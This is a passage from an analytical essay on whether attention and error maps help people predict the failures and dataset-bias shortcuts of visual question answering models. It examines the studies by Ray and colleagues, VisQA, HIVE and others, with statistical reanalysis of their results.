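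Both relevance scores are also low, at about half the agreement between two people's maps. Das and colleagues found that a map highlighting only the centre of every image correlates at 0.458 with human maps, because people tend to ask about things in the middle of a photograph. A program that predicts where people look in an image when they have no question to answer reached 0.497. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, this program's correlation fell to −0.063 and the best VQA model's to 0.114. A model's map may therefore look relevant partly because both the map and the important object are near the centre, which would help explain why relevance is such a weak sign that the answer is correct.

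Other studies of saliency maps support the idea that people look for a match between the map and the object. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) asked people to judge how well maps aligned with an object, such as a beagle. Participants accepted maps that spilled over the object's edges more readily than maps that covered only part of it, and they preferred maps with an almost binary division between bright and dark. Both preferences concern how a map is drawn, so a designer could make a model look more reliable by changing only the colour scale.

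People also tend to overestimate how often a model is correct. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted that an image classifier would be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. They recognised 79.4% of its correct outputs. These figures imply that they also expected it to be correct in about 58% of the cases where it failed.

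### How an error map works

If the model can attend to the right region and still misread it, a viewer needs to know where misreading is likely. Ray and colleagues' error maps, which are heatmaps generated by a second network, are meant to show the regions where the model is prone to err.

The researchers first train this second network to predict whether the VQA model will answer incorrectly, using examples on which the model's success or failure is already known. Given a new image and question, the network produces a score for failure. The researchers then apply Grad-CAM to that score instead of to the score of an answer such as "yellow". This gives a second heatmap, which shows the regions that favour predicting failure.

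The project page, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, explains how to read the attention and error maps together. If the error map is empty, or bright somewhere other than where the model attended, the answer is usually correct. If it is bright on the attended region, the answer is usually wrong. For example, the model answered "people" to the question "Who uses this bathroom?" when the correct answer was "patient". Even without the error map, an answer is probably wrong if the model's attention is clearly on something irrelevant. In one example, the model attended to a car instead of the painted lines and answered that the image did not show a parking lot.

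The page shows the second network's predictions on 100 randomly chosen examples, so readers can check how good they are. In the counts below, an answer is right only if it exactly matches the listed answer. This is a little strict, since "kite" is wrong where the listed answer is "kites".

| | Network predicted an error | Network predicted a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (46) | 28 | 18 |
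| Model right (54) | 8 | 46 |

The network was right in 74 of the 100 cases. Although a hundred examples is a small sample, the network seems to have mostly learned which types of question the model is bad at. It predicted an error for all 14 questions about colour, although the model got at least six of them right. The model got twelve of the 42 yes/no questions wrong, and the network missed all twelve. The only yes/no question for which it predicted an error was one the model got right.

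That is useful to a person who doesn't know the model, but the error map appears to offer much more. A bright patch on a tie suggests that something about this particular tie is likely to confuse the model, although the network might have predicted an error for any question about a tie's colour. On the project page, the researchers multiplied each error map by the predicted probability of failure, so the brightness of those maps partly reflects this general prediction.

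### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

The table splits the workers' accuracy by whether the model was right or wrong, with both percentages rounded to whole numbers. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the workers' accuracy in the two cases.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when model right | Accuracy when model wrong | Accuracy overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
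| No map | 64% | 49% | 57.18% | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Standard attention map | 63% | 50% | 56.87% | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| New explanation, first version | 60% | 60% | about 60% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| New explanation, second version | 65% | 55% | about 60% | 0.52 | −0.13 |

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas for the last two columns:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

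Here H and F are the shares of the model's right and wrong answers that workers expected to be right, and z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The criterion, c, measures the general tendency to say "right" (negative c) or "wrong" (positive c), and is zero for someone who favours neither.

Workers without a map expected the model to be right on 64% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. These rates correspond to z-scores of about 0.36 and 0.02, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.34 and a bias (c) of −0.19, so workers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. A person with this sensitivity who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 60% of the time. With either version of the new explanation, they would do so about 64% of the time.

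The standard map changed neither number by much, which somewhat weakens Ray and colleagues' explanation. If relevant-looking maps persuaded people that wrong answers were right, workers who saw the maps should have said "right" more often than workers who didn't, but they said it slightly less often. The maps may have misled people in both directions, with some making wrong answers look convincing and others, which highlighted irrelevant regions, casting doubt on correct answers. Or workers may have mostly ignored the maps and judged by the image and the question. The averages are consistent with both possibilities. The near-equal relevance scores explain why the map couldn't help, but they don't show how many people it misled.

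The first version of the new explanation raised accuracy on wrong answers by 11 points, from 49% to 60%. About eight of those points came from a greater readiness to say "wrong", and about three from better discrimination. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.34 and only the criterion had moved, from −0.19 to 0.01, accuracy on wrong answers would have reached 57%. The gain on wrong answers came with a four-point drop in accuracy on right answers.

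The second version produced a smaller gain on wrong answers, six points, but more than half of it came from workers getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on right answers also rose by a point. The two versions improved this ability equally, and differed mainly in how suspicious they made workers.

Which is better depends on how serious a missed error is and how often the model fails. If the model were right 90% of the time, people judging at the same rates would be correct 62.5% of the time without a map, 60% with the first version and 64% with the second. With the first version, they would still catch more errors, but they would also mistake so many correct answers for errors that they would do worse overall than with no map.

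The gain in sensitivity is also less certain than the change in criterion. The gain was about 0.17, and for groups of this size, a difference in d′ has a margin of error of 0.11 to 0.15 if all ratings are independent. But five workers judged each item, and they probably found the same items hard. If 20% of the variation came from the items, the margin would be 0.15 to 0.20, about as large as the gain. It would be smaller if all groups judged the same items. Both versions produced nearly the same d′, which is some reassurance.

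Benk and Miller show that an interface can shift people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. They had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI help, and the shift was largest, at −0.34, when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion was no more stable. The task is quite different from predicting a VQA model's errors, since participants judged whether the theme was present, not whether the AI was right.

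### The advertised 30%

The abstract of Ray and colleagues' paper puts the benefit of the new explanations at "an expected 30%", without specifying what it is a percentage of. The figure can't be in percentage points, since accuracy would then have been close to 90%. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a page about the method on a site for explainable-AI tools, reports the same benefit as 3%, from 57% to 60%, and adds that there is plenty of room for improvement.

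The three-point gain is what remains of the first version's 11-point gain on wrong answers after subtracting the four-point loss on right ones. The model was right a little more than half the time, so the two changes nearly average out. As a relative improvement, the result could look small or large depending on the starting point:

| Measure | Without a map | With the first version | Relative gain |
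|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 57% | 60% | 5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 49% | 60% | about 23% |
| Overall accuracy above 50% | 7 points | 10 points | about 40% |
| d′ | 0.34 | 0.51 | 50% |

A figure of 30% lies within this range, but none of these measures gives exactly that. The word "expected" may mean that the figure comes from a score that predicts how much a map will help, and not directly from the workers' judgements. The three points overall and the 11 points on failures are much more useful for someone deciding whether to put error maps in a product.

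### Why a helpful map can be unfaithful

User studies are slow and expensive, so Ray and colleagues built a score that estimates a map's helpfulness without them. As XAITK describes it, the score has two parts. When the model is right, a map should point to relevant regions, meaning that it should resemble the human map from VQA-HAT. When the model is wrong, the map should point to the regions that the second network associates with errors. The score thus simulates a viewer who trusts relevant-looking maps, and rewards maps that would lead such a viewer to the right conclusion. (Two of the scores have changed places between two of the paper's tables; the text agrees with the earlier table.)

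Ray and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between their helpfulness scores and workers' accuracy, but it probably rests on very few points. If they compared groups, they had at most four, and one of those had no map to score. With three points, a correlation of 0.97 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. XAITK recommends the score for developing maps quickly and says it can't replace the accuracy of real users.

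Ray and colleagues also admit that maps can score well without being faithful to the model. Suppose a developer has a program that predicts the model's errors fairly well. The developer draws a bright patch on the relevant object when the program predicts a correct answer, and somewhere else when it predicts an error. Workers who trust relevant-looking maps would then predict the model's failures well, and the maps would get a high helpfulness score, even though they were based on the program's predictions rather than the model's attention.

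A plain message that the answer is likely to be wrong might well help users more than any of the maps. On the 100 examples from the project page, the second network's predictions had a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0.5 for workers who saw the new explanations, though the comparison is rough because those workers judged other items. The message would also be less misleading, since nobody would take it for a picture of how the model reached its answer.

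Conversely, a faithful map can be unhelpful. If a model attends to the correct region but still answers wrongly, an accurate map of its attention will look reassuring. Making the map less reassuring would mean showing something other than the model's attention. Error maps avoid this by adding a second picture and leaving the first unchanged, but the explanation is only meaningful if the second picture is faithful to the second network.

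One of Ray and colleagues' attention maps comes from a module they trained to resemble human attention. According to the project page, the map nearly always highlights a relevant, central region, even when the answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses the term "plausibility" for how satisfying people find an explanation, and argues that researchers should test faithfulness by intervening on the model, because people's impressions can't establish it. Ray and colleagues' map was plausible by design, which made it a poor guide to correctness, since it looked good whether the answer was right or wrong.

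A low relevance score also doesn't mean that a map is unfaithful. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared the regions that two newer models focus on with the human maps in VQA-HAT and found correlations of about −0.20. The paper treats this mismatch as a property of the models, which don't have to focus on the same regions as people. A viewer who expects them to would probably distrust many of their correct answers.

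An unfaithful map could be acceptable for predicting failures, as long as it worked. But the developer's warning-light map would be useless for judging bias, because a patch drawn from a forecast of correctness carries no information about how the model reached its answer. Ray and colleagues didn't ask their workers about bias.

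## Interviews with experts: the VisQA study

Jaunet and colleagues did ask about bias, but they asked six experts instead of lay people. They built VisQA for people who train VQA models and want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Their working hypothesis was that a model's attention maps reveal whether it is reasoning or exploiting dataset biases. Correct judgements by the experts would be evidence for this only if the researchers had an independent way of knowing when the model was exploiting a bias. They used a rule based on how common the model's answers are, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on how good that rule is.

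### The tool

VisQA shows the inner workings of a small version of LXMERT, a 2019 model that takes a question and a list of the objects a separate detector has found in the image. Nine of the model's layers relate words to words, and five relate objects to objects. Five blocks of four layers then bring words and objects together. That makes 34 layers with four heads each, or 136 attention maps. By this count, 56 maps link only words, 40 link only objects, and 40 link words and objects. A heatmap laid over the image would not show most of this, including what the model does with a word like "and".

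The opening view shows each map as a small rectangle, coloured by how concentrated its weights are. For each row of the matrix, the program calculates what percentage of the words or objects it takes to reach 90% of the weight. If 4 of 36 objects hold 90% of a word's weight, the figure is 11%, which falls in the most concentrated colour category (below 12%). If the weight is spread evenly, it takes 33 objects and the figure is 92%. The user can then open any map as a full matrix, or click on a cell, such as the one where the word "knife" meets a certain box, to find all the heads with a high weight there.

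Users can also type a new question about the same image or switch off any head, which the paper calls pruning. A pruned head stays in the model, but all its attention weights become equal, so it passes on a plain average of everything instead of giving more weight to particular words or objects. The model then answers again.

A comparison view subtracts one map from another. For the questions "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?", it showed a head that linked the colour word to a train only if the train had that colour. This is close to the best evidence one could hope for in favour of the working hypothesis, because a model that relied on the usual colour of trains would have little need for such a head.

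VisQA as built works only for models that receive a list of detected objects. Most current vision-language models divide the image into patches instead, and Jaunet and colleagues expected the larger number of patches to make the matrices hard to display.

### When does a model count as biased?

The rule comes from GQA-OOD, the benchmark in which Kervadec and colleagues scored common and rare answers separately. All four also worked on VisQA. GQA-OOD builds on GQA, a set of 1.7 million questions that a program generated from annotated photographs. The annotations sort the questions into narrow groups, so one can count how often each answer is correct within a group.

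Take an invented group of 100 questions about the colour of roses, where the right answer is red 60 times, white 20, yellow 10, pink 8 and blue 2. The average is 20 per answer. To label single answers, Kervadec and colleagues treat an answer as common if its count is more than 1.2 times the average, here 24, and as rare if it is less than 0.7 times the average, here 14. Red is therefore common, yellow, pink and blue are rare, and white is in between. They then estimate what the model was doing:

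| Model's answer | True answer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Common ("red") | Rare (blue) | Exploiting a bias |
| Rare ("blue") | The same rare answer (blue) | Reasoning |
| Common ("red") | The same common answer (red) | Unknown |
| Other combinations | | Unknown or borderline |

Jaunet and colleagues cite this work but use different cut-offs. They say a model exploits a bias if it wrongly gives one of the 20% most frequent answers when the correct answer is among the 20% least frequent. With five possible answers, only red counts as most frequent and only blue as least frequent. A model that answers "red" for a yellow rose is therefore biased under the benchmark's definition but not under the VisQA paper's. The VisQA definition doesn't work as stated for yes/no questions, because 20% of two answers is less than one answer, and Jaunet and colleagues don't explain how they handled these questions.

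Kervadec and colleagues checked that accuracy on rare answers reveals the biases of a model as a whole. They trained the same model on a balanced set of questions and on an unbalanced one, which was bound to teach it more biases. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% after balanced training and 59.8% after unbalanced training, but accuracy on the rarest answers fell from 24.6% to 18.3%. This is good evidence that accuracy on rare answers reflects a model's biases, but much weaker evidence that the label on a single answer is correct. Kervadec and colleagues themselves call their labels estimates from "proxy rules", which they use because nobody knows the true labels.

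The most obvious gap in the rules is that they miss biased answers that happen to be right. When Kervadec and colleagues applied the rules to the full-sized LXMERT, 30.0% of its answers were common and correct, and 11.6% were rare and correct. The rules don't label any answer that is both common and correct, and these make up more than 60% of the model's correct answers.

One of the VisQA paper's examples probably falls in this gap. The model correctly answered "mirror" to "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", but answered "no" to "Is there a mirror in this image?" "Mirror" is the right answer to the first question in 85% of cases, so the model may well have been guessing. A rule that requires a wrong answer can't catch this. The researchers became suspicious because they asked the second question, which they could do without an attention map.

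The rule also counts errors that have other causes. For the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", the small LXMERT answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence, although the knife was at the bottom. The object detector had missed the knife, so the model never received it. The map the researchers show links the word "knife" to various other objects, mostly fruit, and they found no attention head that linked it better.

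"No" is the right answer to 67% of similar questions, so in this case the model gave the less common answer, and Jaunet and colleagues saw no evidence of bias in the frequencies. (The benchmark would probably have left the question out altogether. It only keeps groups with a normalised entropy below 0.9, where 1 means that all answers are equally common, and a split of 67 to 33 gives −(0.67 × log₂ 0.67 + 0.33 × log₂ 0.33) = 0.91.)

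But suppose the knife had been at the top, the detector had still missed it, and the model had answered "no". The model would then have given the common answer when the rarer one was true. That pattern is supposed to indicate bias, yet the error would have come just as much from the detector. One could argue that falling back on the common answer when the evidence is missing is itself a way of exploiting a bias, and I think that is fair as a description of the answer.

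But a model that guesses only when its detector fails has a different problem, and needs a different fix, from one that ignores a good image.

To find out how much the detector mattered, Jaunet and colleagues trained an "oracle" model on objects that human annotators had marked, rather than those the detector found. It scored about 80% on questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for the ordinary model. They then trained an ordinary model that started from the oracle's weights, a method the team describes in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*. This "oracle transfer" model linked the word "knife" to two boxes that the detector had labelled as handles, and answered "no". The researchers conclude that it had adapted to the missing knife by using the handles. That may be right, but "no" is also the most common answer to such questions, so the model could have guessed.

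The benchmark's figures also suggest that the detector contributes to LXMERT's errors. LXMERT gave a common answer in place of a rare one on 25% of questions under the usual definition of "rare", and on 42% under a much stricter one. For an oracle model, the figure hardly changed. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that a model with perfect sight depends less on biases. If so, poor vision causes many of the errors classified as bias under the rule. Either the model missed the object in question, or missing objects often in training led it to learn which answers are common.

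The hair-dryer example is harder to classify. Asked "What is the woman holding?", the oracle transfer model answered "remote-control" instead of "hair dryer". The paper describes this as a frequent answer but adds that it isn't among the ten most common answers to the question. Both can be true if there are more than fifty possible answers, since the top fifth then extends beyond the first ten, and the error could then count as bias. But the experts noticed that the detector had missed the hair dryer and found hands, a knob and something it labelled "television". If the model based its answer on a hand and a television, it was using the image, and "remote-control" wasn't a bad guess.

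Researchers can label bias exploitation more reliably by planting a false cue in the training data. Without a planted cue, a score for bias judgement measures agreement with a rule about frequencies, and the experts' results should be interpreted accordingly.

### Six experts, 36 judgements

The six experts had experience building deep neural networks and had not helped design VisQA. Each had a remote session, averaging two hours, that began with step-by-step training in analysing the maps. They then used VisQA on six image-question pairs, with the model's answers hidden. For each pair, they predicted whether the model's answer was correct, predicted the answer itself and judged whether the model had exploited bias, explaining their thinking aloud. The paper's description of the sessions doesn't mention feedback after each judgement.

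The model was the oracle transfer version, which answered 57.8% of GQA questions correctly. The researchers balanced the six pairs by whether the answer was right or wrong, whether it was common or rare, and whether the model seemed to use bias or reasoning. They judged bias and reasoning from their own impressions using VisQA, so the selection of test items depended partly on the tool being tested.

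The paper reports only averages. Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, a doctoral thesis, gives each expert's scores, which correspond to the following numbers of correct judgements out of six:

| Expert | Model right or wrong | Exact answer | Bias or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
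| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All, out of 36 | 27 (75%) | 22 (61%) | 27 (75%) |

(The thesis prints the first expert's score for correctness as 0.6, which is impossible with six items. Four out of six fits the reported average.)

The 75% for bias is almost certainly the share of all judgements that were right. The paper calls it a "precision", which normally means the share of "biased" verdicts that were right and ignores any biased pairs the expert missed. But the thesis calls the same figure accuracy, and the individual scores support this. Two experts scored 0.83, or five out of six, and with six pairs an expert could only have a precision of 0.83 by calling every pair biased. Accuracy also fits the paper's comparison with 50% for random guessing.

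It is less clear which of the experts' judgements counted as correct. They were scored out of six, so every pair must have had a label, including those whose true answer was common. But when a model gives a common answer that is correct, the benchmark doesn't determine whether it reasoned or exploited a bias. In an earlier version of the paper, Jaunet and colleagues wrote that they had compared the rarity of the question with correctness, while in the published version they mention only rarity. If they counted every answer that wasn't demonstrably biased as reasoning, an expert who recognised a lucky guess would have lost a point.

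Bias and correctness are also hard to separate in this design, because the paper's definition makes every biased answer wrong. Suppose that three of the six answers were wrong and all three counted as biased. An expert who could predict failures, and called every expected failure "biased", would score as well on bias as on correctness without knowing how the model had reached its answers. If only two of the three counted as biased, a perfect predictor of failures would still get five out of six. The average scores for bias and correctness were identical, and three of the experts scored the same on both. The other three had different scores (the fourth expert got five right on correctness and only three on bias), so not all the experts were following this strategy. Still, the 75% for bias can't be treated as a success separate from the 75% for correctness.

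Jaunet and colleagues compare their results with those of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whose workers also reached about 75% accuracy in predicting failures. Those workers had only feedback, so the similarity doesn't support the use of attention maps. The earlier version of the VisQA paper cited the same study as a negative result for other tools.

Experts predicted the model's exact answer 61% of the time, compared with 51% for workers with feedback. At least two of the experts' six questions were yes/no questions, where guessing is right half the time. On such a question, anyone who can see the true answer and correctly predicts whether the model will be right also knows the model's answer. The gap between the experts' 27 correct predictions of whether the model would be right and their 22 correct predictions of its exact answer therefore probably comes from open questions. An expert may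 well foresee that the model will fail to recognise a hair dryer without foreseeing that it will answer "remote control".

The experts' comments give some idea of how they used the maps. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", they saw that the first layer linking words with objects matched "shorts" to its box. All six concluded that the model had found the objects it needed. One added that without a good match at this stage, the model could hardly recover and might fall back on dataset biases.

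The experts liked the tool. All six found the attention matrix and its interactions the most useful part, and four found the statistics on individual heads the least useful. *Visual question answering* repeats the paper's conclusion that the results are encouraging. But the experts also complained that it was hard to tell how much a head influenced the model's answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain an answer by pointing to a head.

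### Switching heads off

If the match between "shorts" and its box matters, pruning the heads responsible for it, so that they no longer match anything, should make the answer worse. Jaunet and colleagues pruned all four heads in that layer. As one would expect from the expert's remark, the weights in the following layers became more even, in some cases nearly uniform, and the answer changed from "yes", which was correct and rare, to "no", which was wrong and the most common answer.

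One case began with the question "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" The model answered "yes", although the picture contained no knife. It correctly answered "no" to "Are there knives in this image?", so it had not falsely detected a knife. It also answered "no" when the researchers swapped "knives" and "pizzas" in the original question. They concluded that the model ignores the first of two things joined by "and".

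Swapping words in the question gave the researchers evidence that at least part of the problem was in how the model read the sentence. The error looks like bias exploitation because "yes" was the most common answer to the original question, but a model that was simply giving the most common answer should have given it in either order.

They then turned to the maps to find out where the misreading came from. The word "and" received little or no attention from other words, whereas "both" received highly concentrated attention in 19 heads, most of them in the layers that process only language. After they pruned those 19 heads, the model answered "no" in either order. They repeated the test on the 34 questions in their evaluation data that contained the word "and":

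| Word order | All heads active | 19 heads pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% |
| Words around "and" swapped | 64% | 74% |

This evidence differs from the experts' impressions. In the hair dryer example, one expert noticed heads with high weights on "is", the question mark and the markers at the start and end of the question, and took this to mean that the model had "correctly transferred the context of the question". It is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong, and the model's answer was wrong anyway. But if 19 specific heads are the source of an error, the model should do better without them. Researchers can check that prediction against the model's answers, however convincing the map looked, and others can repeat the test on other questions.

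With only 34 questions, though, the result is fragile. The percentages correspond to 21 correct answers before pruning and 26 after. In the swapped order, the number rises from 22 to 25. Since the model answered the same questions both times, judging the gain requires knowing how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, but the paper gives only the totals. In the most favourable case, five answers improved and none got worse. If pruning were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, the probability of a split at least this one-sided would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. If six improved and one got worse, it would be 0.125. In the swapped order, it is 0.25 at best.

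The question about knives and pizzas is presumably one of the five that improved. The researchers got their idea from this question, so it can't also confirm the idea. Excluding it leaves four improvements and raises even the most favourable probability to 0.125. The gain may well be real, but the sample is too small to establish it.

A larger sample would not show why pruning helped. The paper reports no control in which 19 other heads were pruned. Some heads in a network may do little good, so removing a random set might also improve a few answers. Pruning may also make the model more likely to answer "no". It had this effect in both examples above, which improved one answer and worsened the other. If most of the errors on the 34 questions were a wrong "yes", a general shift towards "no" would raise accuracy even if the model understood "and" no better. Ruling this out would require separate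 results for questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no".

The same caution applies to the hair dryer. Jaunet and colleagues pruned the heads that linked the woman and the word "holding" to the knob and the television, and the answer changed from "remote-control" to "cell phone", a more common answer that was also wrong. So those heads influenced the answer, but this doesn't establish that the television led the model to answer "remote-control". Removing only the television's box from the model's input, while leaving the heads alone, would test that more directly.

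None of these interventions tests whether people can read attention maps. The researchers who chose the heads knew the model thoroughly and had as much time as they wanted, and the maps gave them a good idea of where to look. An expert in a two-hour session had to judge six answers without seeing the answers or how the interventions changed them.

The pruning test would have been easy to enlarge, unlike a study with human participants. VisQA loads about 1,500 question-image pairs by default, and if the 34 questions containing "and" came from these, they make up about 2% of the pairs. At the same rate, the 132,062 questions in GQA's validation data would include about 3,000 with "and". That would be enough to detect a gain of a few percentage points and to compare the 19 heads with many random sets of the same size.

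## What expert feedback can and cannot validate

The 75% that Jaunet and colleagues report for bias rests on 36 judgements, six by each of six experts, of which 27 were right. Wilson's formula, a standard one for small samples, gives the 95% confidence interval for a proportion p out of n:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The experts were right in 75% of 36 predictions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 86%. They probably did better than chance, but their true success rate could be mediocre or very good. They predicted the model's exact answer correctly in 22 of 36 cases, and the interval for that rate, 45% to 75%, includes the 51% that lay workers with feedback reached in 2018.

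Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 36 judgements as independent when all six experts saw the same six pairs. If one pair was easy, all six experts probably got it right, and their six correct answers provide little more evidence than one would. The correction for repeated trials by one person also applies here, with six judgements per pair and ρ as the share of the variation that comes from the pairs. If ρ is 0.2, the 36 judgements provide as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval for bias widens to between 52% and 89%. If ρ is 0.4, they provide as much as 12, and the interval runs from 47% to 91%, which no longer rules out guessing.

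Each expert also contributed six judgements, but this seems to matter less. The experts' scores for bias ranged from three to six out of six, which is about the spread one would expect from six equally good judges. (With only six people, real differences in skill could still be hiding in there.)

A confidence interval also assumes that the items are a random sample, and Jaunet and colleagues picked theirs by hand. The three properties they balanced have eight combinations, so six pairs can't include one of each. Two of the six questions contained the word "and", which is rare in the evaluation data. Random selection wouldn't have solved the problem either, because if a bias affects one question in ten, six random questions will miss it 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Asking a hundred more experts about the same six pairs would give a precise estimate for those pairs, but it wouldn't show how well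 experts judge others.

Jaunet and colleagues concede that hypotheses drawn from single instances "cannot be confirmed or denied", and write that the tool should supply cues for statistical tests run elsewhere.

### What the experts would have scored without maps

A larger sample would not show how much the maps helped, because nobody did the task without them. Random guessing is a fair baseline only if experts without maps would have guessed at random, which is implausible. Lay workers in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues predicted failures about as well from feedback alone, so a score this high doesn't require a map. The maps may still have helped the experts, since the model and questions in that study were different. There is no figure for how well either lay people or experts judge bias exploitation without maps.

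The experts had several things to go on besides the attention maps. People who build neural networks know how such models tend to fail. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that VQA models of their time often answered from the first few words of the question, did badly on questions that called for common sense, and tended to answer "white" when asked for a colour. Someone who knows this can predict some failures from the question alone.

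The experts also had far more preparation. Their sessions took two hours, including training, while the lay workers' failure-prediction task took ten minutes on average for 100 images. If the training included the model's answers to some examples, it also gave the experts a little feedback.

VisQA normally displays how often each answer is correct for the type of question being asked. Jaunet and colleagues hid the model's answers during the test, but they don't mention hiding these frequencies. An expert who could see them could judge bias without any attention map, by finding the true answer in the photograph and saying that the model is exploiting a bias if that answer is rare. This is close to the rule that the researchers used to label bias.

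Users can also type their own questions, which is how the researchers found that the model was probably guessing about the mirror. If the experts could see the answers to such questions, they could test the model directly, and a correct verdict might come entirely from that test rather than from the attention maps. The boxes around detected objects are also informative without the maps. The hair dryer was missing from the detected objects, which was an excellent reason to expect a wrong answer, and a plain list of those objects would have shown that it was missing.

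A control group of similar experts could separate these sources if they got the same training, photographs, boxes and frequencies, but with the attention weights hidden or shuffled. Untrained lay workers scored 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between that score and 75%, the study would need about 220 independent judgements per group, or about 36 experts judging six pairs each.

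### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

The experts' praise for VisQA doesn't make up for the small numbers. Several studies have measured both what people think of an explanation and how well they do with it, and the two often don't match.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. For half the plates, the explanation was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised; for the other half, it was four photographs of plates the AI considered similar. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong, they were less likely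 to answer correctly with the ingredient lists (48% of the time) than with the photographs (63%).

Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point difference is based on fewer than 200 judgements per kind. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. None of the explanations was a heatmap, so the finding is more about ratings in general than about attention maps.

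In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. They were right 64% of the time with both explanations, but this time 62% preferred the photographs. So people's preference depended on the task. Failure prediction and answer prediction are artificial in the same way, because they force participants to study the model, whereas someone who only wants an answer may ignore the explanation.

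Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight of them preferred the photographs, unlike the people who had made the same decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more carefully. VisQA's experts also had to explain their thinking aloud, so their 75% may reflect unusually close attention.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies for *HIVE*, each with 50 lay participants, using image classifiers. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction, without the species name, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.15. With photographs of everyday objects, participants believed 70.8% and 55.2%, a d′ of about 0.42.

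In another task, participants saw maps for four answers and had to pick the correct one. They chose it 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 26.4% of the time when it wasn't, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the model was wrong, they could still identify the answer it had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps apparently gave them some idea of the model's prediction, which helps identify the correct answer only when the model is right.

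Kim and colleagues asked participants three times to rate, on a five-point scale, how well they understood the method. The average was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after participants had learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better. Participants still wanted explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

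Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias for participants' belief in wrong predictions, but their study has no condition without explanations either. They left it out because participants who saw neither a class name nor an explanation would have had no basis for their answers. So the explanations may not have caused the belief, though they clearly did little to correct it. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises other objections, including that people's fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. Most of its criticism concerns models that compare images with stored examples, and barely affects the Grad-CAM results.

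Specialists may rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for clinicians, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. It also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The two studies used different kinds of map, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the survey could not have shown whether the maps helped clinicians. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

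### Engineers looking for faults

Developers of image classifiers use heatmaps for much the same purpose as VisQA's experts. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five of them for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. All had used heatmaps to spot cases where a model relied on something irrelevant, and one called heatmaps a requirement for understanding how to improve a model. But one said arguing from heatmaps was often "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether a few odd maps represented a pattern or noise. Several made decisions based on what Sun and colleagues call "gut feeling".

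Another engineer wanted to check every map but usually had time only for images from categories the model got wrong. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it works poorly for biases because a biased model can still answer correctly. For example, a model that answers "yellow" to every question about the color of bananas will be right whenever the bananas are yellow, and an engineer who checks only the failures will never see those maps.

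Sun and colleagues then built a tool that groups heatmaps by the objects they highlight, and gave it to 12 developers. The researchers had planted a false cue by adding a green star to a third of the pictures of men in a gender classifier's training data. In the test pictures, only women had stars, and the model mistook 77.6% of the women for men. All 12 developers recognised the star's effect. They rated the tool 5.92 out of 7 for usefulness in understanding the model's weaknesses, and found it easier than their usual methods.

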